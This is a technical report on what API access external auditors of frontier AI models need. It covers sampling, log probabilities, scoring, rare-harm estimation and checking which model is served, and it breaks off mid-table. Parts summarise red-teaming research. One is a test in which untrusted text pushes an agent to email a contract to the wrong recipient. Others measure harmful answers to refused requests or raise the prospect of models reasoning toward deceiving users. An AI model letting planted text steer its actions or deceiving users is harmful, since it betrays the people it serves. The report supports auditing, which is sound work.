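# What query-level access external auditors of frontier AI models need

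## What does an auditor send to a model, and what comes back?

In an external audit of an AI model, a person or organisation outside the model's provider tests the model or checks the provider's claims about it. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers queries to it, whether or not it built the model. Much of the debate about such audits concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best available. Many developers of these models do not release the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. An outside tester then has to work much as a customer does, by sending text and reading the reply.

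Auditors mostly send that text through an application programming interface (API), a channel meant for software rather than for people typing into a chat window. An API request can include settings along with the text, and the response can include numbers. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves one named model. Query-level access is everything an auditor can send to a running model and receive from it without seeing its weights or internal activity. Endpoints differ widely in how much of this access they offer.

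### The path of one query

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. That question is the user message. The model usually receives a system prompt first, containing instructions from the provider or the business deploying the model, such as to answer as a pharmacist's assistant or to decline questions about dosage. An auditor using an API can often write the system prompt, and Anthropic's API for its Claude models has a separate field for it. In a finished product, such as a pharmacy's chatbot, someone else wrote the system prompt and the auditor may never see it.

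Software splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* puts a token at about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer sequence. This repeats until the drawn token marks the end of the answer, the answer reaches a length limit, or the answer contains a stop string that the sender specified.

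A reply is one of a great many that the model could have given to the same question. Two runs that differ at the third token can end in opposite advice, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

Many current models also work through the problem in a long stretch of text before they answer. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It bills customers for these tokens and reports how many there were, but does not show them through its API. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and many of its models return no reasoning by default. Hidden reasoning is reasoning that a provider withholds or shows only in summary. An auditor can easily receive a one-line answer and a bill for several thousand tokens they cannot see.

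The last components on the path are filters, separate programs that inspect the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request before the model produces anything or stop an answer partway through. The customer can arrange for a different Claude model to answer declined requests, and the response then includes the name of the model that produced it. If the medicine question comes back with a refusal, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter. An auditor would want to report these as different findings, but may not be able to tell them apart from the wording of the reply alone.

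### From logits to probabilities

Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random, and it enters through the softmax. Write zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A second setting, logit bias, adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens before the draw.

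In this example, the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the model is about to produce the first word of its answer about the two medicines. The table gives each token's probability and, in brackets, the natural logarithm of that probability, called the log probability or logprob.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, bias of +3 on "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0.644 (−0.44) | 0.865 (−0.15) | 0.455 (−0.79) | 0.399 (−0.92) |
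| No | 1 | 0.237 (−1.44) | 0.117 (−2.15) | 0.276 (−1.29) | 0.147 (−1.92) |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.087 (−2.44) | 0.016 (−4.15) | 0.167 (−1.79) | 0.054 (−2.92) |
| Sorry | −1 | 0.032 (−3.44) | 0.002 (−6.15) | 0.102 (−2.29) | 0.399 (−0.92) |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. "Sorry" opens fewer than one answer in 400 at temperature 0.5, about one in 31 at temperature 1, and about one in ten at temperature 2. The frequency an auditor measures at one temperature therefore differs from the frequency users see at another. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software picks the most likely token, here "Yes". Even then, Google Cloud promises only "mostly deterministic" responses.

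Adding a bias of 3 to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e³, or about 20. The ratios among the other tokens don't change, so "Yes" is still 2.7 times as likely as "No".

Log probabilities have two convenient properties. First, the log probability of a whole sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The probabilities themselves have to be multiplied, and the product soon becomes too small to handle. Second, at temperature 1 the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits (−0.44 minus −1.44 is 1, and so is 2 minus 1), so the log probabilities of all tokens determine the logits up to a single unknown constant. An auditor who uses log probabilities has to find out whether the endpoint computes them before or after it applies temperature and bias,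 because the results can differ widely, as the table shows.

### What an interface can offer

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* shows a full set of controls. A customer can set the temperature between 0 and 2 and add a bias of between −100 and 100 to any token, with the extremes effectively banning or forcing it. The customer can also request the log probability of each token in the answer, along with those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which are called top-k logprobs, where k is the number of tokens. Google Cloud's request format also has fields for log probabilities. OpenAI notes that support for its settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, so a given endpoint may not accept every setting on the page.

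OpenAI returns log probabilities here only for text that the model itself has produced. Scoring returns log probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, so the auditor can measure how likely the model was to produce an exact sentence, even one it might never produce in a thousand tries.

Two further settings remove candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-p keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. In the table above, at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 would keep "Yes" and "No" and make "Sorry" impossible. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens and, despite its name, is unrelated to top-k logprobs. Both settings can hide rare behaviour from an auditor, because a behaviour that begins with an unlikely token may never appear in the samples, even though the model's own probabilities haven't changed.

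A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so that an auditor can in principle repeat a query and get the same output. OpenAI and Google Cloud promise only a best effort to make outputs repeatable. OpenAI has paired the seed with a fingerprint, a code in the response identifying the configuration of the machines and software behind the endpoint. A change in the fingerprint can explain why the same seed no longer gives the same text.

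Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and having the model continue from there. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks for the Greek name for the sun, with three lettered options, and the prefilled answer ends with an opening bracket. The natural next token is a letter, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret a paragraph of prose.

Providers have begun to withdraw several of these features. OpenAI now marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models reject prefilled answers. *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts.

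### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about audits usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. The most common definitions come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who borrowed the terms from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs, sends them to the model and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the activity of some artificial neurons or the probabilities behind the choice of tokens. White-box access is full access: the auditor can see the weights, internal activity and gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output) and can train the model further. Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box" access, a form of grey-box access that comes close to white-box,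 in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

They also coined the term "outside-the-box" access, for material about the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. This access is independent of black-, grey- and white-box access, so an auditor could have all of it without being able to query the model.

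Query-level features do not fit this scheme neatly. Casper and colleagues class token probabilities as grey-box, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, likewise place access to log probabilities between black-box access and access to the weights. Yet where an endpoint supports them, any paying customer can get log probabilities by setting one field in an ordinary request. Brundage and colleagues put logits and the model's visible reasoning under grey-box access in their glossary, but in their list of access types they include output probabilities in the basic ability to query a model. They also group system prompts with information about a system, such as summaries of training data, although the system prompt is part of the input to every query. Temperature, seeds, logit bias and prefilling reveal nothing internal by themselves, so they count as black-box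 features, but many interfaces that people call black-box lack them. An audit described as "black-box" may therefore have used a chat window or an API with most of these controls, so readers need the list of features to know what the auditor could have found.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so documents alone cannot show how the finished one behaves. Queries can show this without exposing trade secrets about how the developer built the model. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They go too far in saying that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the auditor's endpoint serves the same model, system prompt and filters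 that users get. Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have white-box access as well, point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

### Who the auditors are, and what they ask

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors that a company hires from third parties that it doesn't, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. In this report, "external auditor" covers both. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluation institutes, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the state bodies. University researchers do much of the published work. Companies hire audit firms when a law or a customer requires a report. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool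 unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

Auditors differ greatly in the access they can get. An institute with a contract can negotiate for features that the public lacks. A journalist who does not want the company to know about the test is limited to what the public endpoint offers, so any change to a public API can affect outside scrutiny.

Four questions recur across all these groups. The first is how often a harmful behaviour occurs. Because the model's replies are drawn at random, the answer is a rate, which a single alarming reply can't establish. The second is whether this is the same model that someone tested. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and have swapped in weaker or compressed versions at busy times without telling anyone. The third is whether the model treats groups of people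 differently. To check this, an auditor can send pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. The fourth is whether somebody else can repeat the finding. Brundage and colleagues report that this often fails, having seen small differences in model version or even in the timing of requests produce substantially different results.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring model treats men and women alike, and rejects it only if the model's answers would be very unlikely were it true. The threshold for "very unlikely" determines how often the auditor will accuse an innocent provider. The choice of presumption also matters legally because it decides which side bears the burden of proof. In their view, the test determines how much access the auditor needs. If reaching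 the threshold with text answers would take too many queries, or would be impossible, the auditor needs more than text. The table matches the features of an interface to the questions they are relevant to.

| Feature | Audit questions it bears on |
|---|---|
| Text answers to repeated queries | How often a behaviour occurs; whether groups get different answers |
| Log probabilities of the answer | How often a rare answer would occur; small differences between groups; which model is answering |
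| Scoring of a supplied text | How likely one exact text is; which model is answering |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k sampling | How often a behaviour occurs under users' settings; whether a finding repeats |
| Seed and fingerprint | Whether a finding repeats; whether something behind the endpoint has changed |
| Logit bias | How likely tokens outside the reported top k are |
| Prefilling | What follows once an answer has begun in a given way; forced choices between groups |
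| Sight of the system prompt | Whether the test matches what users meet; whether a finding repeats |
| Sight of the reasoning | Whether a behaviour occurs that the final answer does not show |
| Notice of filters and of the serving model | Whether the model or a filter refused; which model is answering |

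## What can text answers establish, and what do log probabilities add?

An auditor who receives only text can estimate how often a model shows a behaviour by sending questions, judging whether each answer shows it, and reporting the share that does. The number of answers they need rises steeply as the behaviour gets rarer. Log probabilities can reduce that number, occasionally to one, but they can make almost no difference for models that reason before answering.

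### Counting answers

If n independent answers show a behaviour at an observed rate p̂, the standard error of that rate is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate p̂ covers the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. If 30 of 1,000 answers recommend a dangerous dose, p̂ is 3%, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers.

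Answers to several versions of the same question are not independent, because a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects the standard error for this by treating related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the uncorrected one. An audit that sends 500 paraphrases of each of 20 questions may therefore provide much less information than 10,000 independent answers would.

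The formula also fails when no answer shows the behaviour, since it then gives a standard error of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no case in n answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If none of 1,000 answers shows the behaviour, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a product that receives a million such requests a day would give 3,000 bad answers.

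By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Measuring its rate to within about 20% takes around 100 occurrences, which requires about a million answers. The table prices these tasks at an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, excluding the charge for the question. The costs scale in proportion to the token price.

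| Task, for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers | Answers | Cost at 300 tokens an answer | Cost with 10,000 reasoning tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one case with 95% probability | 30,000 | $90 | $3,090 |
| Measure the rate to within about 20% | 1 million | $3,000 | $103,000 |
| See one case with 95% probability, for each of 313 questions | 9.4 million | $28,000 | $967,000 |

Most auditors could afford the first row. The last is out of reach for most university groups if the model reasons at length.

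Auditors also have to grade the answers. A million answers are too many for people to read, so auditors usually use a second model, whose errors can outnumber the real cases of a rare behaviour. If the grading model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce about ten false positives for every real case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. People can check the flagged answers, but that won't reveal the cases the model missed.

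Small differences between groups take many answers to detect for the same reason. Suppose a hiring model recommends one applicant in 50% of its answers and an otherwise identical applicant with a different name in 51%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level needs about 39,000 answers for each name.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round refusals, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, the two models no longer matched. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least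 one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A precise rate for one wording of a request can still be misleading, because another wording may have a very different rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and estimated the rate of harmful answers to each rewrite. For the model Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a close paraphrase. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has good reason to use some of it to test more wordings instead of collecting more answers to the same one.

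### Three grades of log-probability access

Endpoints that return log probabilities do so in three grades, and each supports different audits.

The lowest grade gives log probabilities only for the tokens that the model wrote. In the earlier example about two medicines, "Yes" opened 64.4% of answers and "Sorry" 3.2%. An auditor who draws "Yes" learns its probability exactly, but learns only that all other openings share the remaining 35.6%. To learn the probability of "Sorry", the auditor has to draw it, which takes 31 tries on average.

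Top-k log probabilities add the most likely alternatives at each position. A single query returns the 3.2%, while 1,000 text answers would estimate it with a standard error of 0.56 percentage points. In the hiring example, if the model answers immediately with a yes or a no, two queries, one per name, give the exact gap for that pair of applications. A token missing from the list can be at most as probable as the least likely token on it, and a later section describes how logit bias can bring missing tokens onto the list.

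Auditors often lose very little when an API returns log probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open-weight models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with YES or NO. They used the probability of YES to rank the solutions by how likely they were to be correct. Using only the top 20 tokens, as a commercial API would require, changed the quality of the ranking by less than one part in 10,000. In the worst of six tests, both verdicts were missing from the top 20 for only 7 of 4,883 solutions.

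The highest grade is scoring, in which the auditor supplies the text and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about one in a million. An auditor would need about three million answers to see the model write that sentence, but only one query to score it.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* to test whether AI agents, models that act through software tools, let untrusted text influence their actions. In one task, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and an outside note names a different recipient. The researchers scored the correct action before and after adding a competing suggestion, and varied only the label that described the suggestion's source as trusted or untrusted. A trusted suggestion lowered the correct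 action's score by 2.1 on a log-odds scale. An untrusted suggestion should have had no effect, but it lowered the score by 1.1. When the models wrote out their actions instead, switching the label changed the action in only 5.4% of cases. Scoring therefore detected an influence that was usually too small to change the written action.

The design also needed many comparisons. Each of the 450 tasks contained eight pieces of evidence and three parts of an action to check, and the researchers scored every subset of the evidence, which makes 256 prompts per task. Sampling each prompt often enough to measure small shifts would have multiplied the cost by hundreds or thousands. They ran the scoring on open-weight models. For two of OpenAI's models, they instead used a forced choice between options, which separated high from low scores on only one of them.

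However, scoring gives the probability of one exact text, and most behaviours that worry auditors can take many forms. Suppose a model gives a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 answers, spread evenly over a million wordings. Each wording then has a probability of one in ten billion, and an auditor who scored a hundred of them could conclude that the behaviour practically never happens. The probability of the behaviour is the sum over all the wordings, so the score for one wording is only a lower bound, and often a very loose one. Since nobody can list every wording, the auditor has to sample or extrapolate to get a better estimate.

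### Estimating behaviours too rare to count

A provider might test a model on 1,000 requests and then serve billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates from a small test set to estimate how bad the worst request will be in a much larger set drawn from the same source.

The researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the tested model's answer shows the behaviour being studied. In most of the experiments, they fixed one harmful sentence per substance and computed its probability after each request, which takes a single pass through the tested model.

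The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory predicts that, under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, once scores are high enough. The researchers fit that line to the ten points and extend it to find the score that, for example, one request in 90,000 should exceed.

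When test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the worst request's probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low in 72% of cases, against 34% for the tail method, and a low forecast falsely reassures the provider.

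Those results concern one fixed sentence per substance. Jones and colleagues point out that the same instruction with its words in another order is just as harmful but isn't counted. To capture other wordings, they went back to sampling. They drew 100 answers (500 for some substances) to each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were more accurate than before, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because they covered a narrower range. Even 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 500. Sampling also required at least a million full answers, where scoring would have taken 10,000 short queries.

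All of this assumes that future requests resemble the test set. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and the researchers did not test this case. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between a typical test and a large deployment.

Importance sampling attacks the problem of many wordings directly. The auditor draws answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, and corrects for the exaggeration. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the audited model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the unsafe model, the estimate is

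p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p_target(xᵢ) / p_unsafe(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The numerator p_target(xᵢ) is the probability that the audited model gives to a text it did not write, which an endpoint can supply only through scoring.

Angell and colleagues built their unsafe models by adding a fixed vector to the audited model's internal activity to push it away from refusal. They matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could also estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, in which plain sampling would usually find no cases. Their current method needs the weights because it changes the model's internal activity. They leave a version that uses only prefilling and output probabilities to future work.

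An auditor with scoring access could try another open-weight model as the unsafe one. But if the substitute hardly ever writes the kind of harmful answer that the audited model prefers, most runs will miss it and give estimates that are too low, while the occasional run that includes it will give it an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, identify this as the central difficulty of the approach. They retrain a copy of the audited model until the event becomes common, while keeping the copy close enough to the original to stabilize the weights given to its answers. They compared their estimates with independently computed reference values for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient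 as plain sampling, even counting the training. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards, and the method again requires access to the model's parameters.

Related work estimates how often a random input makes a particular rare token the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this problem for small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared searching for inputs that produce the rare token with extrapolating from the model's logits. The search did better, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in the same setting, using the model's internal activity. The methods in both papers are further from what an outside auditor can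 do today.

Text alone can be enough to estimate probabilities below the limit set by the rule of three, but only for certain behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models produce extremely long answers. Length is a matter of degree, so an auditor can see how close an answer came to the threshold even when it falls short. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, and generates variations that produce answers at least as long. It then raises the length cutoff and repeats. If each round keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000, without the auditor having to wait for one by chance. The study obtained estimates from as few as 200 answers and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models.

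The result depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate them by drawing random points in a mathematical space and converting each to the nearest tokens. They say the resulting probabilities provide a common basis for comparing models and do not estimate what happens in deployment. The method also needs a severity measure that rises gradually. A leaked password is either in the answer or absent, so an auditor looking for one cannot rank the answers by severity and keep the highest.

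| Approach | What the auditor needs | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Text | Rates down to about 1 in 10,000, with 10,000 answers per request |
| Forecasting from the worst requests (Jones and colleagues) | Scoring for one fixed wording; many text answers per request otherwise | Claude models; forecasts of up to 90,000 requests from 100 to 1,000 |
| Importance sampling with a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Scoring, and weights to build the unsafe model | Five open-weight models; rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers |
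| Importance sampling with a retrained model (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Two small models; events as rare as one in a billion |
| Climbing through degrees of severity (Eshra and colleagues) | Text, and a behaviour that comes in degrees | Twelve models, including two frontier ones; artificial prompts |

### Calibration and training data

Log probabilities also let an auditor check whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. For multiple-choice questions, top-k log probabilities give the model's confidence in each option from one query. With text alone, the auditor has to ask each question repeatedly and count how often the model picks each option. If it picks one 80% of the time, even 100 answers leave a standard error of 4 percentage points. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report"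 (2023) shows that the model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its initial training, and clearly less so after the further training that turned it into a product.

Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text rely on scoring. An author may want to know whether a provider used their book, or an auditor may suspect that the training data included a benchmark's questions. Models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on, so the auditor scores the text and checks whether the result is unusually high. Plain or formulaic text also scores highly, even if the model wasn't trained on it. Researchers have therefore tried comparing the score with another model's, or looking only at the least likely tokens, on the theory that text outside the training data will contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability.

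The evidence that these tests work is weak. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran several of them on models with known training data and between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. The first reason they give is that developers train on enormous collections and pass over most texts only about once, so each text leaves a faint trace. The second is that unseen texts overlap heavily with seen ones, through quotations and stock phrases. Some earlier successes had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, so a test could succeed by detecting a text's date.

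A narrower test, which uses the order of questions in a benchmark, works better. Many benchmarks have a standard order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should score that order no higher than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's scores for a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order scores reliably higher, the model was almost certainly trained on the file, and the auditor can calculate the chance of a false alarm. The method worked for test sets of 1,000 examples, but it can't be used on a single book or article, or on a benchmark that the developer shuffled before training. An auditor should therefore treat a high score for one text as a reason to ask the provider for its records, not as sufficient evidence on its own.

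### When probabilities save queries

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that log probabilities allow more accurate estimates of a model's capabilities and tendencies, because evaluators can measure its performance directly instead of sampling. They cite Miller, whose argument has a condition that matters a great deal for current models.

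Miller starts from the law of total variance. Suppose an auditor puts n questions to a model and takes one answer to each. Let xᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. The average score varies for two reasons: another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. The two parts add up:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n

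where E stands for the average over questions. Reading xᵢ from the log probabilities removes the second part. If the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6, so log probabilities cut the variance by two thirds. An auditor with text alone can approach the same figure by asking each question several times. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths.

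*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, each pair on identical questions, and found that randomness in the answers, which log probabilities could remove, usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, if each model answered each question once and the analysis ignored that the questions were the same, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matching the answers question by question and averaging over many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. The same technique would help an auditor compare two versions of a model.

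For programming tasks, though, the auditor can't get xᵢ from token probabilities and has to sample, because no single token determines whether a program works. Miller recommends token probabilities only for questions that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Frontier models now do much of their work in such reasoning.

### Why reasoning changes the calculation

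Suppose a model writes some reasoning r and then a one-word answer. Let q(r) be the probability that the answer shows the behaviour, given that reasoning. The log probabilities of the answer token give q(r), which depends on the particular reasoning that the model happened to write. The auditor wants p, the probability over all the reasoning it might have written:

p = E[q(r)]

where the average now runs over reasoning drawn from the model. There is no shortcut through scoring the answer directly after the question. That measures how the model answers without having reasoned, which may be quite different.

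The auditor therefore draws n runs. They can count how many answers show the behaviour, or they can average the values of q(r). Both methods give p in the long run. The variance of the count is p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of the average is Var(q)/n. The law of total variance connects them:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Log probabilities remove the last term, so they save a share of queries equal to E[q(1 − q)] divided by p(1 − p). This saving is large only when the reasoning leaves the answer open.

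| What happens after the reasoning | p | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|
| q is 0.1 in every run | 0.10 | All but one |
| q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
| q is 0.98 in a tenth of runs and 0.02 in the rest | 0.116 | 19% |
| q is 1 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest | 0.10 | None |

Gulati and Wunder's results give some indication of which row describes real models. Their models gave a YES or NO verdict on a worked solution in the prompt, much as a reasoning model gives its answer after its own working. Between 68% and 96% of the verdict probabilities, depending on the model and the set of problems, were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. For those solutions, two randomly sampled verdicts would agree at least 96% of the time, so knowing the exact probability adds little to an estimate of how often the model says YES. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters and the problems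 were all mathematical, so the figures for a frontier model could be higher or lower.

Probabilities near the ends of the scale still help an auditor who wants to rank answers. Two YES verdicts with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.98 are identical as text, but the second may deserve a closer look. Gulati and Wunder measured how often a randomly chosen correct solution ranked above a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the figure was 58% using the text verdict alone and 87% using the probability. In all six of their tests, using the probability improved the result by at least 14 percentage points. An auditor with time to read only a few hundred transcripts could use log probabilities to choose which ones, even where these don't improve the estimate of the overall rate.

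When a behaviour is rare, a value of q close to 0 can mean two different things. Suppose p is one in 10,000. If every line of reasoning leaves a one in 10,000 chance of the behaviour, one query with log probabilities gives the right value, while counting answers would take a million queries. If instead one line of reasoning in 10,000 leads to the behaviour and the rest lead to safe answers, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs to see the bad reasoning once, with or without log probabilities.

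A small sample can't distinguish these cases. If q is one in 10,000 in each of 100 runs, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of runs could still follow a line of reasoning that the auditor hasn't seen, and q could have any value at the end of it. The second case seems more worrying for the behaviours that safety auditors look for, such as deceiving a user to reach a goal, because a model would plausibly reason its way to them before acting.

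An auditor could in principle use importance sampling to search for the rare reasoning. Angell and colleagues give a formula in which the unsafe model writes both reasoning and answer, and the auditor weights the pair by its probability under the audited model. They did not test it on reasoning models. The formula requires the endpoint to score reasoning that the auditor supplies, and long reasoning makes the weights unstable, because small differences between the two models multiply over thousands of tokens. Averaging q(r) requires less access, because the provider can keep the reasoning hidden as long as the endpoint returns the log probabilities of the answer that follows it.

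## How can an auditor check which model is answering?

An audit's findings apply to the public service only if that service runs the audited model. Safety evaluators generally assume that it does. *Trust from afar*, a study of remote model testing, starts from the problem that API access alone does not prove which model is running.

Models sometimes change while their names stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes two cases. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, and recorded the switch in its public changelog. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected the bugs, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A provider may also train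 the model further, alter its system prompt (as happened to Grok on X three times in 2025), or store its weights at lower precision so that it runs more cheaply (quantization). Companies that resell access to models, or host models built by others, can save money by quietly serving a cheaper one.

The auditor needs a reference to compare the endpoint with. For an open-weight model, they can run the published weights. For a closed model, they can use the developer's own API if they suspect a reseller of serving a different model. If they suspect the developer, the only reference is the answers or log probabilities they saved during the audit, and without these they cannot make the comparison later.

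### What probabilities add in theory

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) for the probability that the endpoint does. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, frame the check as a test of the hypothesis

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in a chosen set and every answer y

The auditor sets the false-alarm rate, usually at 1% or 5%, and looks for a test with high power, meaning a high chance of detecting a real difference. A test that detects nothing does not prove that the models are the same. A difference may be too small to detect with that sample, or may appear only on other prompts.

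The number of queries needed depends on the number of possible answers, n, and on how far apart P and Q are. This distance is usually measured by the total variation distance ε, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) describes how the requirement changes when a tester can ask for the probability of any outcome as well as draw samples. The last column below applies the paper's bounds to a single token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, with ε = 0.1. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful only for comparing rows.

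| What the auditor has | Queries needed | Example |
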